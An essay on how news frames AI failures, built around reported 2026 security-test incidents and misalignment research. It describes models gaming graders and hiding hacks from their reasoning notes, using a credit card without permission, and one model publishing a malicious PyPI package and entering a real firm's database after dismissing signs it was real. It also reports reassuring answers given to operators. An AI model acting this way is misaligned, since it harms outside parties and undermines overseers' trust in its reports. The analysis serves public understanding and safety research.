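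The other two countries with mostly negative feelings were Egypt and Palestine. This is some evidence against the coverage explanation, because English-language news from the Middle East was much less negative about AI than North American news. However, most Egyptians and Palestinians presumably get their news in Arabic. A Gallup scientist suggested to Gault that general stress may affect how people feel about AI, which seems likely in a place at war.

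The worried Western countries have similar newspapers, but they are also rich, and their citizens may see more to lose from a technology that could replace office workers. Across the whole survey, people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and felt better about it, but Gallup can't tell whether use builds trust or trust encourages use. Thirty-seven countries are too few to work out how much coverage matters when they also differ in wealth, trust, AI use and politics. Following several countries over time would be more informative, especially if a large AI story dominated the news in some and went almost unreported in others.

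## Which framings misdescribe how AI systems fail?

Stories of evil machines and software glitches both poorly describe how AI systems went wrong in 2025 and 2026. In the best-documented cases, a system kept working on the task its developers had set, used means nobody had intended, and discounted signs that it was doing harm. People who expect malice or a faulty line of code will look for the wrong thing.

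The main framing experiments, including those by Hoes and Gilardi, Brodeur and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues, measured opinions but did not test whether readers understood how an AI system had gone wrong. The judgements here about which frames mislead are therefore based on comparing frames with documented failures, not on evidence about readers.

### Four kinds of misalignment

Developers train AI models partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, software or another model grades the attempt, and training makes behaviour that earns high grades more common. Misalignment can start when the grade measures only part of what the developers wanted.

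Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to capture. It has nothing to do with breaking into computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes an example from the training of Claude Mythos 5. On one task, the model concluded that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it expected the answer key to list 6. Anthropic searched the training records for cases in which the model recognised a rule and argued its way around it, and found them in 1.7% to 3.4% of training episodes, depending on the stage. The most common argument was that the tests would not check whether the model had followed the rule.

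Other developers see the same problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, acknowledge that in rare cases the model tried to game its grading during training.

A model has learned an unintended goal when it pursues something that only resembles what its developers wanted, and keeps doing so in new situations. A reward hack, by contrast, may work on only one task. Researchers can't read a goal directly from a model, so they infer it from how the model behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on.

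Anthropic tested this by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. It then gave this version and eight ordinary Claude models a simulated security exercise that they could not complete honestly. The instructions said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. In 38% of runs, the version trained on those tasks attacked a simulated outside company to get the answer. None of the ordinary models did. The trained version seems to have learned to pursue the reward whether or not doing so helped the people who set the task.

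How far small cheats predict larger ones is still disputed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. They also cheated in a chess test, but they missed or ignored some obvious shortcuts, and the researchers found almost no misalignment beyond reward hacking. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states the more worrying view, but the article also reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

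Deceiving users or evaluators means giving them a false picture of what the system did or why. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to a passage from its safety report quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while it works. Over the run, hacking-related words in those notes fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks grew by a factor of:

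$$\frac{1.26 \times 0.364}{1 \times 0.112} \approx 4.1$$

Penalizing the model's reasoning probably made it mention its hacks less often, since it kept mentioning them at about the same rate in a comparable run without the penalty. This drop would have misled someone who read only the notes into thinking that the problem was shrinking, but the figures don't show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

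A model can also reason about being watched without deceiving anyone. OpenAI published the reasoning of an experimental model that had been told not to use code. The model considered whether anyone would know if it did, concluded that they would, and obeyed. The headline "AI wonders whether it can break the rules unseen" would be accurate but would leave out that the model obeyed. This is only partly reassuring, since its obedience seems to have depended on expecting to be checked.

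The remaining kind of failure is overstepping limits to complete a task. In one of Mythos 5's training tasks, the model had to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's credit card. The model wrote in its reasoning that paying with the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, but it went ahead because this was "a sandbox anyway". In this case it was in fact running in a sandbox, which is a closed test environment.

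### A security test that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

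The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the machines connected to the real internet. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

The case that worries Anthropic most involved Mythos 5. The model reached the real internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions. To get into the fictional company, it later published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One leaked login details, which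 the model used to enter a firm's live database.

Early on, at action 81, the model wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading the package to the real site would be an attack and not okay, but it concluded that the internet was probably simulated and carried on.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning as stated. For the September assessment, its researchers ran several tests of whether the model had simply made a mistake.

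In a first test, separate copies of Mythos 5 viewed the results of the model's actions one at a time and labelled 79% of them as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in its reasoning for about 1%. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the reasoning acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model went beyond its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the mistaken belief that the internet wasn't real had been the main cause, weakening it should have led to fewer attacks.

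When the researchers added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model went ahead when its actions might harm real systems, but mostly stopped when told that they would. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which describes the behavior better than malice or confusion does.

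In another test, the model received a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of the four incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. But when researchers interrupted the replayed run to ask about possible harm, Mythos 5 admitted to it in only 13% of cases. The figure rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Giving operators a more reassuring answer is not the same as hiding evidence, but a reader who learns only that the model concealed nothing would get too favourable an impression of its openness.

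These percentages are approximate because other AI models did much of the classifying, and small changes in the wording of a question changed the answers. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and its staff for a separate investigation.

The other models behaved differently. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued. An internal research model broke into one company's application, realised the company was real and stopped without being told to. Its stopping may have been luck, because in most replays it carried on. A headline about what "AI" did omits these differences.

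### Were the headlines wrong?

The word "hacked" is accurate because the models used weak passwords and other basic flaws to enter systems whose owners had not agreed to a test. A company that loses control of its data has suffered a break-in, regardless of what the model wrote about simulations in its reasoning.

"Broke out" is accurate for the OpenAI models, which exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, but misleading for the Claude models, which used a connection that people had left open by mistake. In later simulated tests, however, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59% of runs. "Breakout" therefore describes a tendency that model has, even though it is the wrong word for what the Claude models did in this event.

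Infosecurity Magazine wrote that three Claude models had reached the internet "to hack third-party organizations". The word "to" suggests that attacking outsiders was the purpose, but the models were trying to find the hidden information in the exercise. The headline of Paganini (2026), *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, is more informative because it includes the faulty reasoning. But Paganini attributes all four incidents to one "root cause", the misconfigured connection. Anthropic's September assessment says that the open connection exposed a second failure, in the models themselves, so Paganini's diagnosis is too reassuring despite the alarming headline.

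Two trade outlets can't represent the coverage as a whole, but headlines of this kind seem incomplete more than wrong. They leave out the false information in the prompts, which makes the models' behaviour easier to excuse, and the way the models discounted good evidence, which makes it harder to excuse. They also omit that the models showed no concealment or private goals, which rules out the most frightening interpretation. Adding these facts would make the story more accurate but not necessarily less alarming.

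Anthropic itself gave the calmest account of the incidents. In July it judged that they had more to do with how people had set up and run the tests than with the models' alignment. Six weeks later it withdrew that judgment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. Journalists who had repeated the July account would have understated the danger, even though they quoted Anthropic correctly.

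Calling such events rare can also mislead. The July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such incident in 50,000 runs would be:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.88$$

The true figure is uncertain, partly because four of the six runs attacked the same company and so were hardly independent. But developers run so many tests that even a very rare failure can be likely to happen at least once.

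There are also good reasons for restraint. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the setting was fake. Anthropic also designed the simulation to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

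A plain sentence can cover most of what happened without calling it a rebellion or a glitch, or playing it down: "During a security test, an AI model attacked real companies' systems after dismissing signs that they were real." Real incidents may persuade people who dismiss predictions about AI, so accurate reports of them matter.

### Six frames compared with the failures

Each of six common frames fits part of the record of AI failures. The last column of the table lists remedies that each frame wrongly makes seem sufficient, though they would help in some cases.

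| Frame | What it gets right | What it hides | Remedy it oversells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent machine | A system can take harmful actions that nobody requested | It may only be pursuing a task or a score | Find the hostile model and shut it down |
| Sudden takeover | More capable systems could do far more damage | Failures can be slow, small and unnoticed | An emergency off switch |
| Mere tool | People set the task and the conditions | The system chooses its own means over many steps | Better instructions and more careful users |
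| Software bug | Faulty tests and settings contribute to failures | Training can produce behaviour that recurs elsewhere | Patch the fault |
| Human misuse | Criminals do use AI | Harm can occur when nobody wants it | Screen and ban users |
| Corporate risk | Failures cost firms money, and firms can prevent many of them | Outsiders may bear the harm | Disclaimers, insurance and contracts |

All four kinds of misalignment can occur without any hostility, but deception and trespass look like malice from the outside, so it is tempting to blame a malevolent machine. The main weakness of this framing is that it presents hostility as the thing to fear, so people may relax when they learn that there was none.

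Anthropic found that a change in training reduced biased reasoning in a model, which the image of AI as a malevolent machine also fails to explain. The company had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed. It released another version, trained without those tasks, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later comparison, more training on such tasks reduced the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

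None of this proves that a future system could not conceal a harmful goal. The evidence covers a few models and a few incidents, and Anthropic warns that misalignment in more capable systems could cause more extreme harm. The takeover frame is right about that risk, but it leaves out how undramatic the summer's incidents were while they were happening. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours each. The earliest took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. An off switch is useful only if someone knows it is time to use it, and nobody did. PyPI's ordinary security system removed the malicious package.

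The "mere tool" frame keeps attention on the people who chose the test, wrote the prompt and left the connection open. Readers need to hear about these people, and stories about an evil machine tend to leave them out. But nobody at Anthropic asked for an attack on a public software site, and no human intervened between the model's actions. Unlike an ordinary tool, the model also needed reminding of its instructions. In the test with reminders, a clear limit usually worked at first but became much less effective after a few more turns.

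Freire and colleagues offer "agentic tool" as a compromise term for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence, but whose objectives and limits still come from human design and use. The term acknowledges that the system acts without suggesting that it has human motives. It conveys less clearly that a system may not stay within the limits its designers specified, so a writer would still have to explain that.

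The software-bug frame fits reward hacking better than it fits the other kinds of failure, because the hack often exploits a real flaw in the grading. Repairing the grader stops the hack on that task but does not remove what the model has already learned from being rewarded. The strongest evidence against the frame is a separate incident described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The access was deliberate, so a faulty connection does not explain those actions.

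Misuse is a serious problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. But in pure misuse the system does what a malicious person wants, whereas in misalignment it does something its developers or users did not intend, and everyone involved may be well-meaning. Google assesses the two separately in its safety report, in chapters on misuse and loss of control.

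The remedies for criminal misuse and for reckless models overlap more than the causes do. A safeguard against criminals can also stop a reckless model, provided it is switched on. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to stop people from hacking with Claude would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, but testers had switched the filters off to measure what the models could do. Banning users would not have helped, because the user was the developer.

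Corporate-risk framing is the hardest to judge because it can include any of the other failures. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to check its connections and read its test records. But this framing focuses on the company's losses, which may not reflect the harm to others. The firm whose database Mythos 5 entered was not taking part in the test, and Anthropic's risk of a lawsuit is a poor measure of what happened to that firm.

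This framing also tends to treat misalignment as something that happens to a firm, rather than something a firm's decisions can affect. Anthropic made a business decision when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5, giving usability more weight than a small decline in alignment test results. A manager who buys such a model takes on the consequences of that decision. It would be useful to ask the seller which behaviours it tested for and what it gave up to make the product more convenient, but standard wording about reputational damage is unlikely to prompt that question.

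Framing AI failures as software bugs may be more harmful in practice than framing AI as a malevolent machine, even though the malevolent machine is an obvious frame to drop. Few managers plan around a malevolent machine, but many know how to file a bug report, install a patch and consider the matter closed.

### The stories that experts miss

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars of AI and related fields in the summer of 2020. The scholars described two common kinds of positive story, in which AI solves the world's great problems or has almost magical powers, and two negative kinds, in which a superintelligent AI takes over or AI threatens people's livelihoods and safety. All the interviewees thought this polarisation was unhelpful, and they blamed the media, science-fiction writers and technology companies that want attention.

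They wanted more stories about AI in everyday life, such as in housework, friendship, care for the elderly, conservation and schools, and about who gains and who loses from it. One social scientist wanted people to remember that the same image analysis can be used in a military drone and a hospital scanner. Chubb and colleagues suggest that such stories are rare because they are less sensational and so attract less advertising money.

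The study records what experts believed about stories, and the researchers say they did not examine the stories themselves. The interviews also predate ChatGPT by more than two years. But the four types still help explain why the 2026 incidents were awkward to report. A model that spends hours on an assigned exercise and harms a stranger on the way doesn't fit stories about AI taking over or taking jobs, or the everyday stories that the interviewees wanted more of. It is closer to a story about an overzealous contractor, except that the model's account of its own reasons is unreliable.

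That last difference makes it difficult to choose verbs. Freire and colleagues point out that a verb such as "says" can make its subject sound like an intentional speaker, and they recommend describing the specific capacities a system has shown. Experiments have mostly found that human-like wording has little effect on trust, so accuracy is the stronger reason to choose verbs carefully. "The model believed it was in a simulation" treats the model's own statements as proof of a belief, which was Anthropic's mistake in July, while "The model's reasoning said it was in a simulation" claims less.

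Avoiding every human-like term would also lose information. Anthropic tied "biased reasoning," which sounds like a human failing, to a measurable gap between how the same model judged the same evidence inside and outside the task. A reporter can use the phrase without misleading readers by describing that test. Anthropic admits that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but readers can understand what the model did without settling that question.

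Researchers could measure whether framing affects how well readers understand the Mythos 5 incident. They could randomly assign people to read about it as a machine's revolt, a configuration error or a reckless pursuit of an assigned task, with the same basic facts in each version. Readers would then say why the attack happened, whether closing the internet connection would have solved the whole problem, and whether the same model might overstep its limits in a different job. The second question would be the most revealing, because people at the company that built the model might have got it wrong in July 2026.
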